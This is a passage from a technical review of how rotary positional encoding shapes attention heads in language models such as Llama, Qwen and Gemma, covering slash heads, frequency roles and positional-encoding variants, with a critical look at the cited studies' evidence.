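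They conclude that queries and keys are both nearly identical across tokens, but in some heads the table fully supports this for only one of the two. In Qwen's L21H15, 29 percent of the keys' squared size lies outside the strongest direction, so the part of a typical key that varies is about 0.64 times as long as the part that all keys share. This variation can raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. It need not destroy the slash pattern, because the queries are nearly constant and the keys vary along dozens of directions, most of which have little effect on a dot product with any one query.

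The near-constancy also helps in shrinking models. Cheng and colleagues removed little-used directions from Qwen's query and key matrices, which cut their parameters by 6.5 percent. Qwen's average LongBench score went from 37.80 to 37.84. A 5.9 percent cut in Llama lowered its average from 38.60 to 38.00.

### Where the constancy comes from

The residual stream varies a lot between tokens, and the query and key matrices are not close to rank one. In Llama's L14H26, the strongest direction has a share of only 0.18 in the query matrix and 0.04 in the key matrix. The constancy of the queries and keys must therefore come from how these matrices act on the particular vectors they receive.

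Cheng and colleagues traced this in layer 0, where the input is only token embeddings. In Gemma and Llama, the embeddings lie roughly on a cone, meaning they all make a similar angle with one axis. Once the model rescales them to a standard size, they have about the same component along that axis, though they differ in other directions.

For each slash head, Cheng and colleagues took the direction that contributes most to its queries or keys and calculated every vocabulary embedding's component along it. In short-range heads, the standard deviation of this component was 4 to 8 percent of its mean in Gemma and 20 to 34 percent in Llama, so the cone is clearly looser in Llama. Along a random direction, the figures were 953 percent for Gemma and 1,312 percent for Llama, so embeddings share no such component along most directions.

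A simplified calculation shows how a head can turn such varied embeddings into nearly constant queries. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and in layer 0 the strongest direction, which the embeddings share, accounts for 31 percent of their squared size. Suppose the other 69 percent is spread evenly over the remaining 4,095 directions. A query has only 128 coordinates, so the query matrix has to discard most directions. If it keeps the shared direction and 127 others, it retains 31 percent of the original squared size from the shared direction and 2 percent from the others. The shared direction then makes up 94 percent of the queries' squared size, close to the 96 percent measured in L0H2.

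Qwen produces the same result in a different way, by adding a learned constant vector, or bias, to every query and key before the rotation. In L0H6, the part of the key that depends on the token has an average length of 7.1, while the bias has a length of 467, so the keys are almost the same for every token. The difference is smaller for the queries, where the token-dependent part averages 6.4 and the bias is 13.5. One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the published lengths and the paper's conclusion both show that the biases are larger.

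In GPT-2, a bias on the keys cancels in the softmax. In Qwen, RoPE rotates the key bias by an angle that depends on the key's position, so the bias's contribution to the score changes with the offset. The rotated bias in effect gives the key a position vector that exists only inside the head.

These explanations cover only layer 0. Many of the strongest slash heads are much deeper, including Llama's L14H26 and Qwen's L21H15. The input to these deeper heads already contains the outputs of many earlier layers, and Cheng and colleagues do not determine what makes the heads' queries so constant.

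### Switching off some of the frequencies

With nearly constant queries and keys, the sum of cosines determines most of a slash head's pattern. To test which frequencies matter, Cheng and colleagues divided the 64 pairs into a high band (pairs 1 to 21), a medium band (22 to 42) and a low band (43 to 64), then left six evenly spaced pairs in one band unrotated and recalculated the attention weights. An unrotated pair still adds its dot product to the score, but this amount no longer changes with the offset.

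| Offset-1 head | Original average | Six high pairs unrotated | Six medium pairs unrotated | Six low pairs unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| Llama L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Llama L1H20 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.331 | 0.341 |
| Qwen L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Qwen L13H13 | 0.664 | 0.108 | 0.629 | 0.654 |
| Qwen L0H6 | 0.655 | 0.120 | 0.558 | 0.647 |
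| Gemma L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Gemma L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Gemma L13H3 | 0.333 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.274 |

In Llama and Qwen, removing six high frequencies reduced the diagonal average by 80 to 90 percent, removing six medium ones reduced it by 1 to 15 percent, and removing six low ones changed it by at most about 2 percent. Cheng and colleagues conclude that high and medium frequencies together produce the slash pattern, but in these heads the high frequencies account for nearly all of the effect.

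This fits the three-frequency example, in which the fastest cosine supplied almost all of the gap between the previous token and its neighbours.

In Gemma, L0H7 depends heavily on its high frequencies, but the averages of L19H13 and L13H3 fell by the same amount whichever band lost its rotation. In L0H1 at offset 4, the average rose from 0.10 to about 0.17 in all three cases. Because these changes do not depend on the band, they probably have a cause other than the missing frequencies, such as a difference in how the averages were computed. We can therefore conclude little about frequency from the Gemma figures for heads other than L0H7.

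*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) found further evidence for the role of high frequencies in other rotary models. It measured how much a head's score differs between a token some distance back and one the same distance ahead. This difference depends on the phases, because a sum of cosines with all phases zero is symmetric around offset 0. Heads that attended more to the previous token tended to have more of this asymmetry, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.53 in three models, and the asymmetry was concentrated at high frequencies. These heads' scores peaked at the previous token and then rose and fell with distance, as a sum of cosines should.

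### Patterns hundreds or thousands of tokens back

Cheng and colleagues also searched for slash patterns at offsets from 500 to 5,000. They skipped offsets 5 to 499, where they expected related words to dominate the measurement, and lowered the threshold to 0.001. This threshold is weak because a head that spread its attention evenly over a text of 6,000 tokens would have a diagonal average of about 0.0004 at offset 563 and 0.0003 at offset 2,294.

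Some heads in Llama and Qwen passed the test, but none in Gemma did. Cheng and colleagues say this is because Gemma's context length is too short for the test. The strongest pattern in their table is in Qwen's L6H2, where average attention at offset 2,294 was 0.0075 on ordinary text and 0.023 on random tokens. Other patterns weakened on random tokens. In Llama's L0H29, average attention at offset 563 dropped from 0.0013 to 0.0007, less than twice the value for evenly spread attention. As at short offsets, either the queries or the keys were nearly constant in these heads.

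Some long-range patterns are probably by-products of previous-token heads, like the second peak at offset 64 in the three-frequency example. L6H2, which has a long-range pattern at offset 2,294, is also listed as a slash head at offset 1. Qwen's frequency formula uses 1,000,000 in place of 10,000, and with that constant each of the seven fastest pairs completes nearly a whole number of turns in the 2,293 tokens between these offsets. All seven cosines therefore return to at least 0.78 of their maximum. Several other offset-1 heads in layers 1, 6 and 24 also have long-range patterns at offset 2,294, as one would expect if the shared frequencies were responsible.

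The frequency test supports the same conclusion. Leaving six high-frequency pairs unrotated reduced L6H2's average attention at offset 2,294 from 0.0074 to 0.0014, but leaving six medium-frequency pairs unrotated raised it to 0.0138. Medium-frequency pairs rotate slowly enough to distinguish a token 2,294 places back from the previous token, so they normally reduce the distant peak.

This explanation does not cover Qwen's L0H15, which has dozens of long-range patterns but does not pass the threshold at any offset from 0 to 4. It is unclear whether such small weights affect the model's predictions, because Cheng and colleagues measured only attention.

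### A proof for a small model

Cheng and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training produces a previous-token head. Their model has two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers. Each prompt lists inputs, each followed by its label, and ends with a new input whose label the model must predict. All the labels in a prompt come from the same linear function, and the inputs come from a fixed set of orthogonal vectors.

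To solve this task, the model can use a version of the induction circuit. The first head copies each input to the label that follows it, and the second finds labels whose inputs match the new one. The proof assumes that:

- every token embedding contains the same constant vector, with the content in separate coordinates, so the embeddings lie exactly on a cone;
- the frequencies that rotate the constant part have cosines that add up to a pulse, which is high at one offset and almost flat at all others;
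- the frequencies that rotate the content are so low that they hardly turn over the length of the prompt;
- training changes only the query matrices, first in one layer and then in the other, while the key, value and output matrices keep values chosen in advance.

Under these assumptions, gradient descent brings the first head's weight on the previous token close to 1. The second head then learns to attend to the matching labels, and the prediction error becomes small. This takes at most a polynomial number of training steps. The trained model also works for linear functions outside the range used in training.

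The pulse starts at offset 0, and the first query matrix learns the rotation that moves it to offset 1, because each label comes directly after its input. According to Cheng and colleagues, the head would instead attend at offset 5 if each label came five places after its input. In this model, RoPE makes attention at a fixed offset possible, and the task determines the offset.

The theorem requires a pulse, and this requirement is strict because the permitted unevenness shrinks as the prompt gets longer. As support, Cheng and colleagues plotted the sum of the cosines for the frequencies that contribute most in each of the three large models, and the plots resemble a pulse. The resemblance can only be rough if a head uses many standard frequencies. For example, if the fastest 21 of 64 pairs contribute equally, the sum one token from the peak is still 91 percent of its maximum. A real head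 can still attend at a fixed offset with such a broad peak, because large amplitudes and the softmax sharpen it, but the theorem does not cover that case.

The theorem gives sufficient but not necessary conditions for a slash head. It assumes the cone and does not show how training produces one. In full pretraining, all the parameters change together, the text is natural language, and dozens of layers affect one another. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent may behave less simply there, although they still expect slash heads to emerge.

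### How much comes from the architecture

Cheng and colleagues describe slash heads as intrinsic to the transformer architecture, but their random-token test supports only the narrower claim that the pattern is intrinsic to the trained model. A slash head keeps its pattern when the text is meaningless, but the test leaves the head's query and key matrices, the token embeddings and Qwen's biases unchanged, and these were all learned in training.

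All heads in a model use the same rotary frequencies, but only 5 to 11 percent pass the threshold at offset 1. Others favour offset 0 or 2, or have no slash pattern. These differences must come from the learned parameters. In the small model used in the proof, the first query matrix starts at zero, so before training every visible token gets the same weight and there is no slash pattern.

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) measures this learned difference directly. It splits the product of the query matrix, the rotation and the key matrix into a static part, which is the product without any rotation, and a positional part, which is the change the rotation makes at a given offset. The ratio of their sizes over a chosen range of offsets, ρ, indicates how strongly position can affect a head's scores. If ρ is zero, the scores do not depend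 on any offset in that range, whatever the tokens are. Heads in the same model differ widely in ρ, although they share one set of frequencies. The measure does not show which offset a head prefers. It was tested only on models without biases, so it would need adapting for Qwen2.5, which has them.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* randomly reordered the rotary columns of the query and key matrices, using the same order for both. This leaves the product of the two matrices unchanged, so the scores before rotation stay the same, but RoPE now rotates the coordinates at different frequencies. The reordering weakened previous-token attention by 31 to 38 percent on average, so the pattern depends partly on a match between the learned matrices and the fixed frequencies.

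When a head's queries and keys are nearly the same for every token, RoPE makes its scores depend almost entirely on the offset. Without a positional encoding, such a head would give every visible token almost the same score. RoPE is not necessary for attention at a fixed offset, since GPT-2 has previous-token heads without it. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that ALiBi might produce patterns as independent of the text as RoPE's, and that patterns in models with sine and cosine vectors or no positional encoding might depend more on context.

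## How rotary models divide frequencies between position and content

Slash heads get nearly all of their pattern from RoPE's fast frequencies. Every head also has slow frequencies, which rotate by as little as about 0.0001 radians per token. The usual explanation of RoPE's success is that rotation makes attention decay with distance, as ALiBi's penalty does by design. This explanation gives the slow frequencies no separate role.

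### Whether rotation makes attention decay

Su and colleagues based this explanation on an upper bound. Draw the amplitude and phase of the l-th coordinate pair as an arrow hₗ, with the amplitude as its length and the phase as its direction. Now take arrows of length 1, turn the l-th of them by ωₗΔ for an offset of Δ, and call the sum of the first l arrows Sₗ. The bound is

|sᵢⱼ| ≤ max |hₗ₊₁ − hₗ| · (|S₁| + |S₂| + |S₃| + …)

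At offset 0 the unit arrows all point the same way, so Sₗ has length l. At larger offsets they point in different directions and partly cancel. In Su and colleagues' plot, the average length of these sums falls by more than half over the first 250 tokens of offset.

A falling upper bound has little effect on a score that is far below it. In a head with 64 pairs where every hₗ equals h, the score at offset 0 is 64h, but the bound is 2,080h. The derivation adds the lengths of the partial sums, 1 to 64, to get 2,080, then multiplies by the largest difference between consecutive values, which is h because the drop from the last value to zero is included. The bound also limits only the score's absolute value, so a score of −10 that shrinks toward 0 with distance satisfies it, even though attention to that key rises.

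In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues trace the decay of attention scores with distance to a special case in which the query and key point the same way before rotation. When they set every entry of both vectors to 1, scores fell with distance. When they drew the entries from a normal distribution, scores showed no clear decay, even when they used the same random query and key at every position. They also prove that the expected score of independent random vectors is 0 at every distance. Trained queries and keys are not independent, so this proof shows only that rotation does not impose a decay by itself. *CoCA* (2023) makes the special case explicit, proving a tighter bound for a design in which each pair of query entries starts at the same angle as the matching pair of key entries.

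Barbero and colleagues also prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key whose phases make the score highest at exactly that distance. The proof does not establish how much higher that peak is than the other scores. In the earlier example with three frequencies, the peak at offset 1 was only 0.02 higher than the score at offset 64.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* shows that a head using only slow pairs favours nearer keys, but much less than it would with a built-in distance penalty. An aligned pair with a frequency of 0.0001 keeps 99.5 percent of its contribution to the score at an offset of 1,000 tokens. If it contributes 10 at offset 0, it loses 0.05 over that distance, whereas the smallest of ALiBi's standard slopes subtracts 3.9.

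### Which frequencies Gemma 7B uses

Each query in Gemma 7B has 256 coordinates, grouped into 128 pairs that each rotate at their own frequency. A pair adds at most the length of its query part times the length of its key part to an attention score. Barbero and colleagues used these lengths, averaged over ten Shakespeare quotations, to measure how much a head relies on each frequency.

In every layer, the slow pairs were much longer on average than the fast ones. The first and last layers used fast pairs the most. Value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern, so rotation is the likely cause. The queries used frequencies in nearly the same way for Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic.

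Llama 3.1 8B showed the same preference, although its frequency formula uses 500,000 instead of 10,000 and so includes much slower frequencies. The long pairs began at a frequency of about 0.0006 in Gemma and 0.0003 in Llama. Barbero and colleagues print 0.0001 for Llama, but their expression gives 0.0003. They suggest that the larger constant gives a model more frequencies slow enough to be useful.

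These lengths only limit how much a pair can contribute to a key's score. A long pair that adds the same amount to every key's score has no effect after the softmax. The measurements were also taken from trained models without altering them, so they show which pairs are long but not how the models would behave without them.

### Fast pairs and positional heads

Two of the 16 heads in Gemma's first layer stood out for their use of fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the query's own token, and head 8 to the previous token. If Barbero and colleagues count heads from 1, head 8 is the L0H7 that Cheng and colleagues list as a strong slash head. A head in the last layer that also attends to the query's own token relies on fast pairs too. Such a head seems to duplicate what the residual stream already does, and Barbero and colleagues suggest that it may be a training "bug".

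RoPE can provably produce attention to the current token or to the previous one if every token has the same query and the same key, with phases that put the peak at offset 0 or 1. For any fixed maximum text length, increasing the norms of the query and key brings the weight at the peak as close to 1 as desired.

Using several frequencies avoids the very long vectors that a head might need if it used only one pair. For example, with one pair at a frequency of 1, the token 44 places before the target is almost exactly seven full turns away, and its cosine is 0.9998. The head would need a maximum score of about 29,000 to give the target 100 times that token's weight.

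Barbero and colleagues checked whether Gemma learned this construction by comparing its actual scores with the scores that perfectly aligned queries and keys would give. The table gives the range over the first few tokens of a text.

| Head | Token it attends to | Score as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, head 5 | Its own | 70–81% |
| Last layer, head 8 | Its own | 80–91% |
| First layer, head 8 | The previous one | 18–45% |

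Barbero and colleagues call the heads strikingly similar to the ideal. I agree for the first two, but the previous-token head differs noticeably. It still works because the previous token scored 11 to 30 higher than the query's own token, and a difference of 11 makes the attention weight about 60,000 times as large.

They also prove that a single head without a positional encoding cannot do this. Their counterexample is a start marker followed by the same token twice. The two copies have identical keys, so a query at the second copy gives both the same score, and neither can get more than half of the attention. The proof applies to a head that works directly on token embeddings, so it does not rule out the multi-layer method in Kazemnejad and colleagues' theorem. But Gemma has these heads in its first layer, where no earlier layer could help.

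### What slow pairs carry

A slowly rotating pair of dimensions gives a key nearly the same score at any position, so a head can use it to detect content. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a Gemma head that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, as at the "m" in "I'm". Otherwise, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text.

They attribute the detection of the apostrophe to fast pairs and the default to one slow pair. The slow pair turns 0.0002 radians per token, or about a quarter of a turn over Gemma's full context of 8,000 tokens. Before rotation, its query at ordinary tokens is always close to (−4.1, 11.3). The dot products with the two kinds of key are:

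- about −85.5 with the key of an ordinary token, which is close to (11.2, −3.5);
- about 24.9 with the key of the start marker, which is close to (−2.5, 1.3).

After division by √256, the marker's advantage is 6.9, so this pair alone gives it about 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token.

Rotation changes these products little within 8,000 tokens, but the method would fail in much longer texts. If the vectors stayed the same, the marker's product would become negative at a distance of about 11,000 tokens. The product for ordinary tokens would become positive at about 12,000 and reach 141 at about 20,000. The head would then attend to distant ordinary tokens instead of the marker.

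Barbero and colleagues prove a general version for a head with one frequency. In a long enough text, some arrangement of the tokens always draws the head away from the content it should attend to. The proof does not cover heads that combine several frequencies, but it suggests why Llama 3's designers needed a larger constant for a context of 128,000 tokens. Others had explained this change as slowing the decay of attention. With a constant of 10,000, even the slowest pair makes about two full turns over that distance, compared with about one twenty-fifth of a turn with 500,000.

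### Leaving the slowest pairs unrotated

If slow pairs carry content and their rotation only interferes with that content, a model should do at least as well without that rotation. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training versions of Gemma 2B from scratch. In their variant, p-RoPE, only the fastest fraction p of the pairs rotates. At p = 0.75, pairs with a frequency below about 0.001 do not rotate.

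They trained each version for 10,000 steps on texts of 8,192 tokens, once on English Wikipedia and once on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. The table gives perplexity on held-out text.

| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| No positional encoding | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Standard RoPE (constant 10,000) | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE with constant 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Fastest 25% of pairs rotated | 4.530 | 6.511 |
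| Fastest 75% of pairs rotated | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest 75% of pairs rotated | 4.459 | 6.468 |

Leaving the slowest quarter of frequencies unrotated gave the best result on both datasets, but it beat standard RoPE by only 0.021 on Wikipedia and less than 0.001 on FlanV2. Barbero and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that the model does not need the slow rotation than that the rotation does harm.

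Rotating only the fastest quarter of the pairs recovered 83 percent of the gap between no positional encoding and standard RoPE on Wikipedia, and 66 percent on FlanV2. Most of what rotation adds to these models therefore comes from the fastest pairs. Yet leaving the fastest quarter unrotated and rotating the rest did little damage, presumably because the next-fastest pairs can serve much of the same function.

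This experiment is an intervention, since the versions differ only in their encoding. Barbero and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test them on longer texts, where unrotated pairs should matter most.

### Separating positional from symbolic behaviour

Barbero and colleagues identified positional heads by inspecting their attention patterns. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) gives exact definitions of positional and symbolic heads. On a given text, a head is positional if its scores depend only on where the keys are, and symbolic if they depend only on what the keys contain. A head with no positional encoding is always symbolic. A rotary head is positional if all the keys are identical.

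A head can meet both definitions only by giving all these keys the same score. Suppose key A is at position 1 and key B moves there from position 2. B must get A's score if only position matters, and must keep its own score if only the key matters, so the two scores must be equal. Urrutia and colleagues extend this to heads that nearly meet both definitions. For these heads, the variance of the scores is at most the mean squared change in score when keys move and positions stay fixed, plus the mean squared change when positions move and keys stay fixed.

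To score real heads, they swap two blocks of a prompt and use cosine similarity to compare the blocks' average attention weights before and after. Suppose the first block has an average weight of 0.6 and the second 0.2, and these weights stay with the positions after the swap. The positional score is 1, because the weight at each position is unchanged. The symbolic score compares (0.6, 0.2) with the reversed pair (0.2, 0.6), which gives 0.6 even though the behaviour is purely positional. Nearly equal weights make both scores high, so the scores separate the two behaviours clearly only when attention is uneven between the blocks.

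Urrutia and colleagues mainly studied a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and repeated the analysis on four other models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families. Each prompt contained 256 lines such as "Alice likes the color Red" and then asked for one person's colour. In the main model, early heads were mostly positional and late heads mostly symbolic. But heads also shifted from symbolic to positional behaviour as the line containing the answer moved from the start of the list to the end. The labels therefore describe a head's behaviour on a given prompt and can change with the prompt.

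Urrutia and colleagues then treated each coordinate pair as a separate small attention head. Slow pairs behaved symbolically, while moderately fast pairs behaved positionally. The fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which means they spread their attention almost evenly.

Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a pair that hardly rotates over the prompt gives a key nearly the same score at any position, whatever the model has learned. Training determines how much of the vectors' length is in each pair in a given head. In the first head of layer 12, most of the keys' length was in the slowest pairs, with some spread over the middle frequencies, and the head as a whole scored fairly high on both measures.

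The method probably could not have detected a previous-token head, which may explain why the fastest pairs showed even attention despite their importance in such heads. The fastest pair completes a turn every 6.3 tokens, roughly the length of one line, so averaging over a whole line cancels most of the pair's pattern. The measurement also starts from a single query at the end of the prompt, while a previous-token head appears as a diagonal across many queries.

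### Tasks that need one kind of frequency

To test whether frequency affects performance, Urrutia and colleagues trained transformers with one layer and one head, and chose the frequencies themselves. They used three tasks:

| Task | Input | Answer | Frequencies that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Symbols, then a number | The symbol at that place | One fairly high frequency |
| Retrieval | Symbol-number pairs, then one symbol | The pair with that symbol | One low frequency |
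| Partial induction | The same, but the symbol occurs more than once | The last such pair | Zero and one that is not too high |

A head that behaves symbolically provably cannot solve the index task, but a purely positional head with one frequency can. All the positional head's keys point the same way, and the angle of its query encodes the target position. The score at each position is then the cosine of the product of the frequency and the distance from the target. A frequency of π/n gives a single peak in a text of n tokens, but above 2π/n a second position can score equally high.

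Different positional behaviours can call for quite different frequencies. An index head must find a target anywhere in the text, so its wave must not repeat. A previous-token head always looks one token back and needs a sharp difference between neighbours. For a text of 100 tokens, π/n is about 0.03, which is high for an index head but far below the frequency of 1 that helps a previous-token head.

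The behavior of trained models largely matched the predictions from the proofs. Accuracy on the index task fell when the frequency was too low, especially for targets in the middle of the text. Too low a frequency gives similar scores to many positions around the target, and a target at either end has these competing positions on only one side. In the retrieval task, too high a frequency hurt performance most at the ends of the text. In the theoretical model, this happens because the query is set to match keys in the middle, so rotation misaligns the keys on either side.

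Partial induction requires matching on content and preferring the later occurrence. A model with one frequency failed at this, while a model with an unrotated pair and a slowly turning pair succeeded. Urrutia and colleagues changed the frequencies and measured the effect, so their experiments show that the frequencies caused the difference in these small models. The experiments do not show that a large model's positional heads would fail without particular frequencies, though Cheng and colleagues found some evidence of this when they tested leaving pairs unrotated.

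### PoPE: content without a phase

In RoPE, a key can change both how strongly each frequency counts and the distance at which it peaks, because the key's own angle enters the phase. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, remove the second effect. Their encoding, PoPE, turns each coordinate of a query or key into a positive number by means of a smooth function called softplus. Writing aᵢ꜀ and bⱼ꜀ for these numbers, the score before scaling is

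sᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ꜀ bⱼ꜀ cos(ω꜀(i − j) − δ꜀)

The sum runs over all d coordinates, so PoPE has twice as many frequencies as RoPE. The learned constant δ꜀ sets the distance at which each wave peaks. Content can make a wave larger or smaller but cannot shift it. A slash head no longer needs keys that all point the same way before rotation, because the learned constants fix the offset for every token.

The clearest test combines matching with counting. The model receives a string of letters, one letter from that string and an offset. If the offset is −3, the model must output the letter three places to the left of the given one. Over three runs, a transformer with RoPE averaged 11 percent accuracy and one with PoPE averaged 95 percent.

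The advantage in ordinary text was much smaller. On OpenWebText, PoPE lowered perplexity from RoPE's 21.55 to 21.33 in a model with 124 million parameters, and from 15.85 to 15.45 in one with 774 million. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues replaced softplus in the smaller model with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, perplexity returned to 21.55. The ReLU version also prevents content from shifting a wave, so separating content from position cannot by itself explain the gain. The gain also depends on how the model computes the sizes of the waves.

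PoPE changes how content and position mix inside each pair. It does not directly test whether models reserve slow frequencies for content and fast ones for position, since every PoPE head still has the full range of frequencies.

### AdaRoPE: frequencies for each head

The standard scheme wastes some of a head's coordinates if the head needs only part of the range of frequencies. Chiang and Yogatama suggest in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) that this happens in heads that attend to distant tokens, because the pairs of coordinates that rotate fastest turn through angles too wide to be easily used. Their analyses of three language models indicated that these pairs did not help with questions about long texts.

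In *FASA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked the 64 pairs in each head by how well each pair's scores alone identified the tokens that the whole head favoured, and found a similar concentration. The best 8 pairs together identified 43 percent of a head's 64 highest-scoring tokens, and the best 16 identified 55 percent, compared with 2 percent for a random choice. Even the best 16, a quarter of the pairs, missed nearly half of the top tokens. The best pairs overlapped by more than 70 percent between datasets.

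*AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) learns the frequencies separately for each head. It also learns how much to scale up each head's scores as the text gets longer, so that many irrelevant tokens do not dilute the head's attention.

They motivated the design with a small model that had to detect whether a marked token lay inside a given stretch of text. With standard RoPE, the model relied mainly on one of its four pairs in the plotted example, and wider stretches shifted its use toward lower frequencies. Fourier analysis predicts this shift, since a broad shape needs slower waves than a narrow one. With learned frequencies, the model used all four pairs and was more accurate.

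Wang and colleagues then trained language models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and AdaRoPE had the highest average accuracy on seven benchmarks for every model design they tried. This intervention provides evidence that different heads benefit from different treatment, but the method changes the scaling as well as the frequencies, so the gains may not come from the frequencies alone. The learned frequencies tended to be lower in deeper layers, which fits Urrutia and colleagues' finding that later heads are more symbolic. This trend is in the layer averages, so there can still be a few high-frequency positional heads near the output, such as the one in Gemma's last layer.

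### Predicting a head's role from its parameters

If content heads avoid fast rotation, this should be detectable from their query and key matrices alone. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* tests this with ρ, the ratio of rotation's effect on a head's query-key product to the size of the unrotated product, averaged over offsets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length.

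For a head with a single pair, the ratio at offset Δ is roughly 2 − 2 cos ωΔ. This is about 0.01 at offset 1,024 when the frequency ω is 0.0001, and averages about 2 over many offsets when ω is 1. Induction heads match tokens by content at any distance, so they should have low ρ. The table compares ρ with how strongly each head behaved as an induction head on repeated random tokens.

| Model | Rank correlation | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
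|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

The relationship has the predicted direction in all four models, but low ρ would not reliably identify induction heads. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the 30 percent with the lowest ρ include about 300 candidates for the ten strongest induction heads. The study treats low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for induction. It reports no control for depth, so if both ρ and induction vary from layer to layer, some of the correlation could be due to depth. It also has no corresponding test on previous-token heads, which should have high ρ.

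A second experiment applied YaRN to only the half of Mistral's heads with the highest ρ. YaRN adapts a rotary model to longer texts by slowing some of its rotations. On texts of 512 tokens, perplexity was 7.63 without YaRN, 19.37 with YaRN in all heads and 12.92 with YaRN in the selected half. At 4,096 tokens, the figures were 5.44, 162.96 and 130.34. Changing half as many heads would probably do less damage whichever heads they were. Without a comparison that changes a random half, or the half with the lowest ρ, the result does not show that choosing heads by ρ made a difference.

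## Absolute position and first-token attention in rotary models

RoPE makes an attention score depend on the offset between two tokens alone only if the query and key contain no information about position before the rotation. Trained rotary heads treat the same two tokens at the same offset somewhat differently at the start of a text and near its end. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri trace the difference to the causal mask and the residual stream.

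### Two sources of absolute position

The mask acts through the softmax. Suppose every score depends only on the offset, and write f(Δ) for the score at offset Δ. The i-th token then gives the token Δ places back a weight of

e^f(Δ) / Zᵢ, with Zᵢ = e^f(0) + e^f(1) + … + e^f(i−1)

The numerator is the same throughout the text, but the denominator Zᵢ gains one term with each later query, which is why weights along a stripe shrink in long texts. If the previous token scores 4 and every other visible token scores 0, the previous token's weight falls from 0.93 for the 5th token to 0.18 for the 250th. The 1/i dilution in NoPE models is the case where all scores are equal. If scores fall quickly with distance, the extra terms add almost nothing, so the weights barely shrink after the first few tokens.

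The other source begins with the first token, which can attend only to itself. Its vector after each layer depends only on its vector before that layer, so its embedding determines all of them. Llama and Mistral put the same marker at the start of every text, so each layer's vector at that position should be the same for every text. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed this with eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. In Llama, the marker's vector grows in length from 1.13 at the embedding to about 594 by layer 5, roughly 14 times the typical length for a token in the middle of a text.

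Later heads read this fixed vector and add a transformed copy of it to other tokens. If a head's weight on the first token varies with position in the text, the size of the copy varies too, much as in the NoPE construction with a marked first token. The residual stream then contains information about absolute position, which enters the queries and keys of the next layers, where RoPE rotates it but does not remove it.

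### How much absolute position explains

To measure the effect, Ruscio and colleagues sampled 4,000 query-key pairs for each head and fitted two regressions. The first, a baseline, has one free parameter for every offset, so it can reproduce any function of the offset, including RoPE's sum of cosines. The second adds the positions of the query and the key. Their measure, ΔR², is the extra share of variance that the second regression explains.

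At a fixed offset, the query's position determines the key's, so the second regression effectively adds only one slope. That slope captures a steady drift along the text well, but only part of an effect confined to a single position.

The texts were 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each.

| Model | Heads | Highest ΔR² | Median of the top 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
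| Qwen-2.5-3B | 576 | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 0.241 | 0.047 |

The top 30 heads in each model all passed a significance test, but the effect is small in most heads. The average for Llama was 0.012, or about 1 percent of the variance. This average was nearly the same on random tokens, so the meaning of the text does not cause the effect.

The effect is also concentrated at the start of a text. ΔR² averaged between 0.25 and 0.31 for the first five queries in Qwen, Mistral and the larger Llama-3.2-3B, and fell to about 0.03 by the 13th to 25th tokens. The softmax denominator would produce this pattern, since adding one term makes a larger relative difference when there are few terms.

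### Removing the mask and the rotation

Ruscio and colleagues then changed the attention computation in the trained models, without retraining them. The table gives the mean ΔR² over all heads.

| Model | Unchanged | No causal mask | No rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 0.0413 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 0.0496 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 0.0391 |

Without the mask, every query attends to the whole text and every softmax denominator has the same number of terms. Ruscio and colleagues credit the mask with the part of ΔR² that disappears when it is removed, and the residual stream with the part that remains. By this measure, the mask accounts for 62 percent of ΔR² for the first five queries in Llama, 80 percent in Qwen and 49 percent in Mistral. Removing the rotation raised ΔR² two- to threefold, which they take as a sign that RoPE normally obscures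 the position information in queries and keys. But models trained with the rotation may behave abnormally without it.

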